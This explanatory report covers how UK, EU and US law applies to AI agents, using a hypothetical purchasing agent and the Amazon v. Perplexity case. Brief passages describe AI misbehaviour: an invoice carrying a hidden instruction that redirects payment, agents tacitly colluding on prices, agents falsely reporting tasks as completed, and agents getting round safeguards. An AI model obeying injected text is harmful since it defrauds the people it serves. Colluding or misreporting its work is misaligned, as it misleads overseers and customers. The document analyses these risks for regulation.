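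Some systems fit more than one level. The insurer Allianz uses seven specialised agents to process a claim for spoiled food. Each agent might be little more than a tool, but together they could be an operator, depending on who decides whether to pay the claim. The DRCF also imagines a large retailer's customer assistant that recommends products, starts refunds within a spending limit and works with other agents that adjust prices. Recommending products is an assistant's work, starting refunds is an operator's, and coordinating over prices is closer to a collaborator's. A firm could sort these actions by autonomy more easily than it could sort the whole product.

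### What brings in each regulator

The DRCF uses the imaginary retailer to explain its members' powers. The ICO, which enforces data protection law in the public and private sectors, would want to know how the assistant uses customers' personal data and whether the retailer has explained this to them. If the assistant offers credit or applies loyalty discounts with no human involvement, its choices may fall under the rules on solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Those rules require meaningful human involvement, so the assistant's autonomy directly affects how the law applies. The DRCF adds that the person involved must be able to oversee the agent's actions and intervene in them, so a token sign-off is not enough.

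The FCA regulates financial services and has no AI-specific requirements. If the retailer's assistant recommends store credit or insurance, the retailer may need the FCA's authorisation. It may also have to comply with the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to deliver good outcomes for customers and avoid foreseeable harm. These questions can arise even if the assistant only makes a recommendation and the customer makes the final choice.

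Ofcom's responsibilities include telecoms, broadcasting and online safety. An agent that searches more than one website or database might count as a search service under the Online Safety Act, although the DRCF stresses that this depends on the facts. Its provider would then have to assess and reduce the risk that users encounter illegal content or content that harms children. This duty could apply to the provider of a public shopping assistant that only searches and reports, but would not apply to the provider of a more autonomous agent that pays a firm's invoices.

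The CMA, which enforces competition and consumer law, might act if the retailer's assistant wrongly blocked refunds, relied on unfair contract terms or steered customers away from rivals' offers. Competition law could apply if the assistant exchanged sensitive information with competitors or colluded with them on price. The DRCF cites simulations in which agents kept prices above the competitive level without being told to collude, though nobody has yet shown this in a real market.

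Only the ICO's rule on automated decisions depends directly on how freely the agent acts. The other rules depend mostly on the activity or its effect on customers. The purchasing agent handles employees' names and emails, so the ICO's rules apply to it. The FCA and Ofcom would probably have little interest in the firm itself, because it pays only its own bills and offers no service to the public.

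A single incident could still involve all four regulators. The law firm Ashurst gives the example of a payment agent that commits fraud with personal data on a streaming platform. Ashurst asks which regulator would act first and whether their expectations would be consistent.

### Autonomy as an excuse

The DRCF's March paper states that an agent's autonomy "does not diminish organisational responsibility for legal compliance". The ICO took the same position on 8 October. Heaton (2026), in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*, quotes Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, as saying that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". The ICO had contacted several developers after reports that agents were getting round safeguards, and it opened a call for evidence on agents and data protection.

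On 30 October the four regulators published a joint statement, the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026). It explains how existing law applies to personal agents, which act for individual consumers, and how the regulators will work together as use of these agents grows. Loosemore summarises it as a reminder that the law still applies to agents, and especially to the companies that offer them to consumers.

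The regulators then told ministers what they expect of companies launching such agents, in a letter of 16 November (DRCF, 2026). Loosemore quotes their complaint that companies' engagement "has not been consistently early or open". He also notes that the government had not published a position on agents that use public services on a citizen's behalf, an issue outside the regulators' main concerns.

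The most detailed questions for deployers came from the FCA a week later, in the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which is for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports that the FCA expects financial firms to show that they understand three things about the AI systems they use:

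- how much autonomy the systems have
- what risks they create
- what controls those risks require, both in real time and under stress.

Firms should also prepare for customers who use agents to deal with them. They need to work out how to recognise an agent, what consents are in place, what the agent may do, and how the customer can get help if something goes wrong. The FCA asks them to consider whether to accept payments on an agent's instructions, and what liabilities they would take on by doing so.

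For the purchasing firm's bank, these are largely questions about apparent authority. If the firm had told the bank about the $2,000 ceiling, the bank would be in a much weaker position after a payment that exceeded it.

The principle that autonomy is no excuse does not settle how several companies should share a loss. The DRCF describes a "many hands problem", in which model providers, system providers and deployers each control part of the agent. It suggests that model providers may build tools for monitoring and emergency shutdown, system providers may adapt them, and deployers may supervise the agent in use. Like Singapore's framework, this divides tasks among the companies but does not set out how they should share damages.

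Albu reports that the FCA holds the firms it regulates, and their senior managers, responsible even if another company supplied the system. A developer that offers payment services or financial advice through an agent may itself need authorisation, even if it calls itself a technology provider.

### Agents that deal with consumers

The CMA had already applied a similar principle to consumer law. Its 9 March guidance, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), tells businesses that they are responsible for an agent's actions in the same way as for an employee's, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A British retailer that argued it was not responsible for its chatbot's statements could therefore expect to lose, as Air Canada did.

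A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers. The fines come from the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Because the cap is based on turnover, not profit, a retailer with £50 million in sales and £2 million in profit could be fined up to £5 million. The law firm RPC explains in *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* that the guidance is not legally binding, although the consumer law behind it is.

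The CMA advises businesses to tell customers they are dealing with AI if this might affect their decisions. It also advises businesses to test an agent before using it, have a person check its work regularly, and fix problems quickly, especially when the agent deals with many people or with vulnerable customers. One of its examples is a refund agent that does not always apply the shop's extended returns policy. The agent could repeat this mistake for everyone who asked until somebody noticed, whereas an employee might affect only a few customers in a day.

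Another example is a comparison service whose agent looks for the cheapest deal that matches a customer's preferences. The CMA expects the service to give accurate results and to disclose clearly how much of the market the agent searched, how it ranks the results and any links with suppliers. This partly addresses the problem of the shopping agent that chose a more expensive item because its operator had a deal with the seller, since an operator that hides such a deal may break consumer law.

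The guidance is of very little use to the purchasing firm. The firm's agent deals with suppliers, so the firm owes them no consumer duties, and the firm is not a consumer when it buys office chairs. If a supplier's agent misleads the firm's agent about a price, the firm would have to rely on contract law or the general law of misrepresentation.

### Two operators, only one of which can pay

The firm could also run a second copy of the purchasing agent with no access to payments. This copy would compare suppliers and enter invoices in the accounts system, and a clerk would pay the invoices at the end of the month. Both copies would be operators, because each completes a defined workflow after a single authorisation.

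Now the fraudulent invoice arrives, with its hidden instruction to use a different bank account. The first copy sends the money to the fraudster, and the firm must try to recover it while still owing the real supplier. The second copy records a false account number, which the clerk has until the end of the month to notice. The agents have the same autonomy, but the firm's exposure is very different. (Removing payment access does not remove every risk. Either copy could leak the same emails, and if the second can place orders, it can still commit the firm to a contract.)

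A supporter of the British scale could reply that an agent's autonomy determines how much human oversight remains. An agent's capabilities show how much harm it could do, but not whether anyone will be able to stop it. The DRCF describes a shopping agent that gathers personal data, compares products, accepts terms, pays and shares data with other companies, all without the user experiencing each step as a separate decision. A list of capabilities would include all of those actions but would not show that the user had no chance to intervene between them. In research quoted by the law firm Lewis Silkin, the CMA states that greater autonomy "also brings greater responsibility".

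The reply is right about the chance of harm. Suppose fraudsters send the firm several false invoices a year, and the agent that can make payments accepts four of them, at $2,000 each. With no human check, the firm loses $8,000. If a clerk reviews each payment and catches three of the four, it loses $2,000. The firm loses nothing directly through the copy that cannot pay, however little supervision that copy has. Autonomy therefore matters much more when an agent can make payments.

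The figures also show a weakness in rules tied to autonomy levels. If the clerk approves every payment without reading it, the firm can describe its agent as an assistant because a person gives final approval, but it still loses $8,000. A regulator could check fairly easily whether an agent has access to a bank account, but it would have to examine the firm's daily operations to learn whether the clerk reviews the payments.

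The FCA's approach considers both capability and autonomy. Albu reports that the FCA's main concern begins when agents go beyond giving information and initiate transactions, move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions at speed and scale. The FCA then expects the firm to understand how much autonomy the system has and to choose suitable controls. The same order makes sense for the purchasing firm, which should first ask whether the agent needs to make payments at all, then decide which payments a person must approve.

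Even careful approval becomes difficult when an agent makes many payments under one instruction. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, has listed consent for multiple transactions and liability for erroneous or fraudulent ones among the biggest issues in payments by agents. In remarks that Pinsent Masons quotes, she said existing regulatory frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents".

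## The European Union: tracing an agent's actions to the laws they trigger

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, regulates "AI systems" and does not define "AI agent". It defines an AI system broadly, as a machine-based system that has some autonomy, may adapt after release, and infers from its input how to produce outputs that can influence its physical or virtual surroundings. Software that reads an invoice, judges it genuine and pays it fits this definition.

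*How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an answer on the European Commission's help desk for the Act, concludes that the existing definitions cover agents. It also calls the Commission's regulatory thinking on agents "only preliminary".

Agents therefore have no special legal status in the EU. A company's duties under EU law depend mostly on what people use its agent for and whom the agent affects, whereas Singapore's ARC framework starts from a list of capabilities and the British scale starts from autonomy.

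### Models, systems and the companies behind them

The Act has separate rules for models and systems. A general-purpose AI model can perform a wide range of tasks and serve as a component of many products, as the language models behind most agents do. The AI system is the finished product, with its tools, instructions and user interface. "Provider" is the Act's word for a developer. For the purchasing agent, the laboratory that trained the language model is the model's provider, the software company is the system's provider, and the firm is the deployer. One company may have several of these roles.

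Model providers must write technical documentation, respect EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", their further duties include testing it against attacks, reporting serious incidents and keeping it secure. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. The European Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk, and it notes that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive.

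A software company that adapts a model for purchasing does not usually become the model's provider. Under the Commission's guidelines, it becomes the provider only if it uses more than a third as much computing power as the original training did, as Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, an April paper for companies that build agents. The guidelines do not bind the courts.

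### How use makes an agent high-risk

Most of the Act's demanding rules apply only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and that product needs an outside assessment. It is also generally high-risk if its provider intends it for a use listed in Annex III. The annex covers eight areas, none of which includes buying office supplies: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services (such as credit), law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

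The provider's intention is hard to determine when an agent can do almost any office task. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, would infer it from everything the provider writes about the product, including contracts and advertisements. If these present the agent as useful for nearly anything and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the agent counts as high-risk. A ban in the terms of service will not help a provider whose advertisements promote the banned use. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

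Companies have more time to prepare because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products now apply from 2 August 2028. The amending law, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the heavy burden on companies partly to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. It took effect on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), which warns companies against treating it as a broad pause.

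Some rules already apply to agents that are not high-risk. The Act prohibits AI systems that cause significant harm by manipulating people or exploiting their vulnerabilities. Providers and deployers must also take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. Before the Omnibus softened this duty, they had to ensure a sufficient level of understanding. The purchasing firm should still train the clerk who can give the agent access to its ledger.

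Since 2 August 2026, providers have also had to design systems that interact with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain these rules, and the Commission's announcement (2026) names AI agents alongside chatbots. Nannini and colleagues point out that an agent often deals with people other than its user. When the purchasing agent emails a salesperson at a supplier, the salesperson may not know that software wrote the message.

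### Nine kinds of agent

Nannini and colleagues argue that an agent's legal profile depends on the domain it works in, the kinds of external action it takes, and whose rights those actions affect. Its internal design matters much less, because most agents share the same basic architecture, a language model that calls tools. The researchers sort common deployments into nine categories.

| Category | Typical actions | Main legal consequences |
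|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Answers queries, looks up orders, gives refunds | Transparency and data protection; high-risk if it contributes to credit or insurance decisions |
| Recruitment | Screens CVs, ranks candidates, drafts rejections | High-risk; data protection rules on automated decisions |
| Coding | Writes, tests and deploys code | Transparency; cybersecurity rules if the code goes into digital products |
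| Finance and accounting | Checks invoices against orders, triggers payments | Data protection; high-risk if it assesses creditworthiness |
| Sales and marketing | Writes to prospects, posts content, runs advertisements | Transparency, including marking of AI content; data protection; platform rules |
| Research | Searches and summarises documents | Transparency; copyright |
| IT operations | Diagnoses faults, restarts and patches systems | Cybersecurity rules; high-risk if it manages critical infrastructure |
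| Healthcare | Summarises records, suggests diagnoses | High-risk as a medical device; rules on health data |
| Personal assistant | Manages email, calendars and travel | Transparency; data protection |

The purchasing agent falls mainly under finance and accounting. It also searches the web like a research agent and reads an inbox like a personal assistant, so the firm's lawyers would have to read three rows. Some rows are also too broad. For example, an agent that only books appointments for a clinic falls under healthcare, but it is probably not a medical device.

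The three variables are more precise than the categories. The purchasing agent's domain is office procurement, and its external actions are sending emails, placing orders and making payments. The people whose rights it affects are mainly the employees and salespeople whose names and messages it handles. Its mistakes could cost the firm and its suppliers money, but the Act's purpose is to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, which a bad order for chairs rarely affects.

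A small change in the agent's tasks could alter the profile. If the agent began checking whether suppliers were financially sound, and one of them was a self-employed carpenter, it might be assessing a person's creditworthiness, which Annex III lists as high-risk. The same check on a limited company would not fall under that listing.

### From an action to a law

An agent can trigger laws besides the AI Act. Nannini and colleagues give an example for each of eight such laws, and the table applies these laws to the purchasing agent.

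| Law | Example from Nannini and colleagues | Does the purchasing agent trigger it? |
|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | A customer service agent looks up an order and logs the conversation | Yes: it handles names and emails |
| Data Act | A home energy agent compiles readings from smart devices | No |
| Digital Services Act | A moderation agent demotes a post on a platform | No |
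| Cyber Resilience Act | A company sells a coding agent as installable software | Only if the firm gets it as software to install, not purely as a web service |
| Product Liability Directive | A financial adviser's agent uses stale data and a client loses money | Not for lost money |
| Medical Devices Regulation | A clinical agent suggests diagnoses | No |
| NIS2 Directive, on cybersecurity in important sectors | An agent repairs control systems at an energy utility | Only if the firm is in a covered sector |
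| Data Governance Act | A platform lets users share data to train other agents | No |

In each example, the agent's effect on the outside world triggers the law. Nannini and colleagues therefore advise providers to begin with a complete list of the external actions the agent can take, the data and systems it can reach, and the people whose rights are at stake. The provider asks whether each tool processes personal data, interacts with a connected product, publishes or moderates content on a platform, or operates in a regulated sector.

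The purchasing agent's email tool processes personal data, so the GDPR applies. Reading messages also triggers the ePrivacy Directive, which protects the confidentiality of communications. The payment tool raises questions under EU payment law. If a bank bought the same agent, the EU's rules on digital resilience in finance would also apply, and the bank would have to write some of them into its contract with the software company.

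The table is less useful for working out who must comply. Nannini and colleagues wrote it for providers, but the GDPR's main duties would usually fall on the firm, because it decides why and how the agent uses personal data. Spain's data protection authority confirmed this approach in its February 2026 guidance on agents, which Nannini and colleagues summarise.

The Spanish authority also adopted a rule of thumb from security research. An agent should have human oversight if it processes untrusted input, has access to sensitive data and takes autonomous actions that affect people. The purchasing agent does all three, because it reads strangers' emails, can see the firm's accounts and sends payments. The firm could comply by requiring a person to approve any payment to a new bank account.

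The table also omits contract law, which is mostly national. If the agent orders sixty chairs when the office needed six, none of the eight laws determines whether the firm must pay for them.

### Twelve steps, most of them for high-risk agents

Nannini and colleagues turn this analysis into twelve steps for providers, numbered 0 to 11. The provider first determines whether its product is an AI system (step 0), who answers for the underlying model (step 1), and whether the system is high-risk (step 2). Even step 0 can be difficult. A supervising agent that delegates to three specialist agents could be one AI system or four, depending on whether anyone sells the specialists separately, and four systems might need four assessments.

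The middle steps cover the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The provider sets up quality management (3), risk management (4) and controls on data and bias (5). It then designs the system's logs, transparency and human oversight (6) and protects the system from attacks aimed at AI (7). Next, it checks whether the Cyber Resilience Act applies (8) and maps the other laws (9). The last steps are a formal assessment of conformity with the Act (10) and monitoring after release, including for changes in behaviour (11).

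The software company would complete steps 0 to 2 for the purchasing agent and record why it is not high-risk. It would then need only steps 8 and 9, since the AI Act does not require the others.

Yet the purchasing agent would benefit greatly from step 7. Like IMDA, Nannini and colleagues want limits enforced outside the model instead of in a prompt. For example, an agent that only summarises email should have a connection that cannot send or delete anything. The AI Act would require this kind of protection for a high-risk agent but not for one that only pays invoices.

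The Cyber Resilience Act may fill part of the gap if the software company sells the agent as installable software. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, and the full requirements apply from 11 December 2027. But this law concerns cybersecurity, so it would not cover an agent that misreads a request and orders too many chairs when no attacker is involved.

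### The same agent screens job applicants

Suppose the firm is hiring an accountant and applications arrive in an inbox that the agent already reads. A manager tells the agent to choose ten applicants to interview and send rejections to the rest. The agent uses the same model, email account and files as before. Its ARC profile and its place on the British scale hardly change.

An agent that starts screening job applicants can become high-risk under the AI Act, because Annex III includes systems for filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. The Act has an exception for narrow procedural tasks, which might cover an agent that only sorts applications by date. The exception does not apply to systems that profile people, and ranking applicants by their experience and education almost certainly counts as profiling.

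The firm may also have become a provider. Under Article 25, a deployer that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. If the software company sold the agent only for purchasing, the firm would have to set up risk management, check the agent for bias, keep logs, design human oversight and carry out a conformity assessment. It could do that assessment itself, since among Annex III systems only biometric ones may need an outside body. Breaching these duties can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

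The firm would need information that only the software company has. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that the Omnibus strengthened the original provider's duty to help in this situation. The provider must hand over adequate technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. This duty does not apply if the provider "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt its system for a high-risk use. A firm that ignored such a warning would have all of a provider's duties but no right to the documents it needs to fulfil them.

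If the software company had instead advertised the agent as "a colleague for any office task", the agent would probably have been high-risk from the start under the Commission's draft guidelines, with the software company as its provider. The firm would have only a deployer's duties, such as assigning competent people to oversee the agent and telling applicants about its use. Most of the compliance work could therefore shift from the firm to the software company.

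The high-risk rules do not apply until 2 December 2027, but the GDPR already restricts solely automated decisions of the kind the ICO's rules cover in Britain. Rejecting a job applicant without human involvement is very probably such a decision, so the firm should have a person review the agent's choices now.

### When does a changed agent need a new assessment?

A high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment before release and another after any "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Changes that the provider specified in advance and documented do not count.

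This definition works well for a conventional software update, which has a date, a version number and somebody who decided to release it. An agent may change without any of these. Suppose the screening agent keeps notes on which candidates managers choose to interview, and uses those notes when it ranks the next group. Over six months, it starts ranking people with career gaps lower. Nobody has updated the software or retrained the model, but mothers returning to work are now less likely to get an interview.

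Nannini and colleagues distinguish substantial modifications from ordinary adaptation. Choosing from a documented list of tools, or looking up information during a task, is not a substantial modification if the provider tested and assessed it beforehand. Retraining the model on data from its use may be one, unless the provider planned for it. The hardest cases are those in which an agent gradually accumulates memories, finds new ways to combine tools or extends its work beyond the documented uses.

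Whether the screening agent's drift was "foreseen" depends on how specific the provider's prediction had to be. The provider might have documented that the agent would learn managers' preferences, but not that it would penalise career gaps. Nannini and colleagues consider this question of interpretation unresolved. A provider could hardly rely on the general prediction alone, because almost any later behaviour would then count as foreseen.

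The Commission's general guide to EU product law does not resolve the problem. It treats a software change as substantial if three conditions are met: the change alters the product's original functions, type or performance in a way the manufacturer had not anticipated; the hazard changes or the risk increases; and someone makes the modified product available or puts it into service. In the screening agent's case, the risk of discrimination has increased, but nobody has supplied a modified product. Nannini and colleagues regard this mismatch between rules designed for one-off changes and systems that adapt continuously as the deepest structural tension in the EU's framework.

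It is also unclear who made the change. The software company built the memory, but the firm's managers supplied the preferences stored in it. If drift counts as a substantial modification, the software company would want to argue that the firm caused it and therefore became the provider.

### Can an agent that drifts comply?

Nannini and colleagues conclude that companies cannot legally place high-risk agents with untraceable drift on the EU market. They describe this as the current legal position rather than a future risk. A provider that cannot detect when an agent has left the range of behaviour the provider assessed cannot show that the agent still meets the requirements on accuracy, robustness, logs and human oversight.

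The paper is wrong about when the high-risk requirements apply. They did not yet apply when it appeared in April 2026, and they will not apply to Annex III systems until December 2027. Even then, some agents may be exempt, because the Act covers high-risk systems that were on the market before a cut-off date, originally 2 August 2026, only if their design later changes significantly. A provider could argue that drift is not a change in design, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

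Once the requirements apply, the conclusion is persuasive, but it covers only agents whose drift cannot be traced. By definition, the provider of such an agent cannot tell whether it still behaves as assessed. The conclusion's reach therefore depends on how many agents fit that description, which providers can partly control by fixing the model version, limiting the tools and clearing the memory between tasks.

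A provider can let its agent keep its memory and still make changes traceable. Nannini and colleagues recommend taking regular snapshots of the agent's tools, memory and rules, monitoring the agent against its original assessment, and setting a threshold that triggers a review. The screening agent's provider could run the same applications through the January and June snapshots. It would have to repeat each run many times, because a language model can give different answers to the same input. If an applicant with a career gap reached the shortlist in 70 of 100 runs with the January snapshot and 20 of 100 with the June snapshot, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance.

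This works less well as agents become more complex. An agent with *k* tools that takes *n* steps can follow up to *k<sup>n</sup>* paths, so ten tools and six steps allow a million. Nobody can test them all before release. The agent's own records may also be unreliable. Nannini and colleagues cite an experiment by Shapira and colleagues in which agents reported that they had completed tasks when the state of the system showed otherwise. A provider would therefore have to check the email account or database itself.

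Nannini and colleagues' conclusion is strongest for systems of several cooperating agents, where they report that no validated methods for evaluating drift have yet been published. Elsewhere, however, they write that providers need not have solved these engineering problems before release. Providers must identify the risks, document how they reduce them and monitor whether this works. That reading better fits the Act's requirement of "appropriate" accuracy and robustness. Under it, imperfect tracing would not keep an agent off the market, but having no means of tracing probably would.

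### Does the Act suit agents?

Gardhouse and colleagues accept that the Act covers most agents, but argue that its design suits them badly because its drafters assumed that a system's boundaries can be set at release, that its risks will stay fairly stable, and that each company will have a clear role. The screening agent's changing memory makes stable risks less likely, and the uncertainty over who changed it makes the companies' roles less clear.

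Gardhouse and colleagues also draw on the Act's requirement that high-risk systems be accurate, consistent and robust. Accuracy is easy to measure when a system labels images, because each label is right or wrong. It is harder to measure in their example of an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance, because the agent has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities, and no single allocation is correct. A shortlist of ten applicants raises the same difficulty. Gardhouse and colleagues think robustness comes closest to what matters for agents, although providers find it hard to achieve in practice.

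The Act requires high-risk systems to allow effective human oversight, but companies buy agents so that people do not have to approve each step. Nannini and colleagues cite a warning by the legal scholar Fink that the overseer may become a "liability sponge", blamed for failures that nobody in that position could realistically have prevented. A manager who receives 400 rankings a day from the screening agent would risk being blamed in this way.

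Responsibility also depends on information that no single company has, because the laboratory knows the model's limitations and the firm knows what work it has given the agent. Outside tools make this division worse. The Act requires written agreements between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, but a provider cannot sign one in advance with the operator of a tool that the agent will find during a task.

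Defenders of the Act can reply that its technology-neutral duties already apply to agents. Nannini and colleagues describe the lack of a legal definition of agents as a deliberate choice, which spares legislators from rewriting the law whenever designs change. A special law for agents would have to define them, but experts have not agreed on a definition, and companies would have an incentive to design products that fall just outside it. The current duties are also flexible because human oversight must match a system's risks, autonomy and context. For a hiring agent, a provider can meet that requirement by having a person approve rejections while the agent schedules interviews on its own.

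The rules for models also support this reply. Providers of models with systemic risk can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that providers must test these models as parts of larger systems with tools, and assess the risks of cyberattack and loss of control. They find that the code requires extensive measures against misuse, a subject that gets relatively little attention in the Act itself.

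The reply shows that the law applies to agents, but Gardhouse and colleagues ask whether it would prevent the harm agents cause. The purchasing agent supports their side, because it can pay a fraudster or commit the firm to a contract, yet the AI Act requires little more than that people know they are dealing with AI. Nannini and colleagues are otherwise more confident in the existing framework, but they find a similar gap. They conclude that, apart from cybersecurity rules, no EU law requires standalone software agents outside the high-risk categories to be safe before release. The gap is easier to defend for purchasing, where a business can negotiate its own protection, than for a personal assistant that a consumer installs.

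Enforcement is a separate weakness. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that governments can afford the expertise needed to supervise agents. When the Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, its evaluation unit had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). After several laboratories' models entered real companies' systems during tests, legal experts questioned how far those powers extend (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). In October, Euronews described the incidents as the first test of enforcement (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026).

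### Compensation for defective software

The AI Act mainly sets duties for companies and does not give victims a general right to damages. The revised Product Liability Directive lets victims claim damages for some kinds of harm. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and EU countries must write it into national law. Manufacturers are strictly liable under it, but a claimant must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them.

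The directive expressly treats software as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it through the cloud. It therefore covers an agent sold as a subscription service, even though the agent may fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

The AI Act can help a claimant prove the defect, because courts must presume that a product is defective if it breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. The manufacturer can rebut this presumption. Courts can also order a company to disclose evidence once the claimant presents a plausible case. The claimant could then use a provider's logs and snapshots to show how the agent's behaviour had changed. If the company refused to produce them, the court would presume a defect.

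The directive deals with changes after sale more directly than the AI Act does. Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably did not exist when the product reached the market. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software, an update, a missing safety update or a substantial modification within their control. Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning when they judge whether it is defective. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour and that behaviour causes harm. A provider therefore could not defend itself by arguing that its agent was safe when sold and became unsafe later.

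Another company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control becomes liable as a manufacturer. A substantial modification after 9 December could also bring an agent already on the market under the new directive, because the law treats the modified version as a new product. The preamble includes modifications caused by an AI system's continuous learning, so in those cases liability does not depend on anyone releasing an update.

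But the directive compensates only individuals, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used for professional purposes. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, so it doesn't fit the example Nannini and colleagues give, in which a financial agent relies on stale data and a client loses money. The client would need to sue under a contract or national tort law. A better example would be a personal assistant that deletes a family's photographs, since the family could claim the cost of restoring them.

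The purchasing firm would get no compensation under the directive if its agent paid a fraudster or deleted the ledger. The rejected job applicant could not claim for discrimination alone either. A proposed AI Liability Directive would have made fault easier to prove in claims over AI, but the Commission formally withdrew it in October 2025. The applicant would have to rely on equality or data protection law, and the firm on its contract with the software company and the national law that governs it.

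## Amazon v. Perplexity: an agent on a website that does not want it

*Amazon v. Perplexity* is an American lawsuit over whether an AI agent may shop on a website whose owner has forbidden it. Amazon objects to the agent's presence even when a customer has asked for it and the order is correct. The case is therefore almost entirely about tool use, including whose access an agent is using when it acts on somebody else's system. The Singaporean, British and European schemes can record that an agent uses websites, but they do not settle whether a website must allow it.

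In August 2026 a federal appeals court decided that, under US anti-hacking law, it is probably the user, not the company that built the agent, who accesses the website. The decision is narrow, and the case continues.

### How the agent shops

Perplexity, an AI start-up, released the Comet browser in 2025. Like Google Chrome, Comet runs on the user's own computer. It has an optional agent called the Assistant, which can find and buy products on websites such as Amazon's.

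In the appeal court's opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Smith (2026) describes how the Assistant works. When a user asks for an item on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions for navigating the site, and the browser on the user's computer carries them out. Judge Smith quotes a brief in which the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and others explain that only the browser communicates with Amazon, so Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly.

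Suppose a user asks Perplexity's browser for printer paper. The browser, running on the user's home computer and logged in to the user's Amazon account, sends Amazon a search request. It then sends a screenshot of the results to Perplexity, which sends back an instruction to click on one of them, and the browser asks Amazon for that page. Amazon built its case on the fact that Perplexity's servers decide where to click, while Perplexity built its case on the fact that the request comes from the user's computer.

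### Amazon's refusal

The companies had already disagreed over an earlier product. Amazon's lawyer writes in *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025) that in November 2024 Perplexity's "Buy with Pro" feature placed customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. Amazon objected, partly because customers might have trouble returning goods bought through someone else's account. According to Kaba, Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep its agents out of Amazon's store until the companies reached terms.

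Comet used the customers' own accounts instead. Amazon noticed this in August 2025 and complained that Comet was posing as Google Chrome. Browsers send websites a short label, called a user-agent string, that identifies the software making the request. Amazon wanted the Assistant to identify itself as an agent, which would also have made it easy to block, but Perplexity refused.

On 19 August Amazon put up a technical barrier, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got past it, according to Amazon's complaint, quoted in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. The companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly altered the label to avoid the block.

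Kaba's letter of 31 October gave Perplexity until the following Monday to comply. Perplexity responded in a blog post, accusing Amazon of "litigious bullying", as quoted by Digital Commerce 360 (2025). Amazon sued in November. In its complaint, Amazon called Perplexity's conduct a trespass that "involves code rather than a lockpick", as reported in Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025).

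### What the anti-hacking law requires

Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal law from 1984. The Act at first protected only government computers and those holding national security or financial data. It now covers any computer used in interstate or foreign commerce, which includes an online shop's servers. It is primarily a criminal statute, but it also lets victims sue. Under the provision Amazon used, a claimant has to prove that the defendant:

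1. intentionally accessed a computer
2. did so without authorisation, or exceeded the access it was authorised to have
3. thereby obtained information
4. obtained it from a protected computer
5. caused losses of at least $5,000 within one year.

The last requirement is easy for a large company to meet. The district court counted the hours Amazon's employees spent building tools to detect and block Comet. At $100 an hour, fifty hours would be enough.

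Amazon also sued under California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA). The law applies to anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or "causes" it to be accessed.

### The injunction: whose permission counts

Amazon asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until the court decides the whole case. To get one, a claimant must show that it will probably win and is likely to suffer harm that money cannot repair. The court also weighs the hardship to each side and the public interest.

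Judge Maxine Chesney indicated that the decision was close, but granted the injunction on 9 March 2026. The injunction barred Perplexity from using AI agents to enter the protected parts of Amazon's systems and required the company to destroy data obtained that way, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. It never took effect, because Judge Chesney suspended it for a week and the appeal court then put it on hold, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

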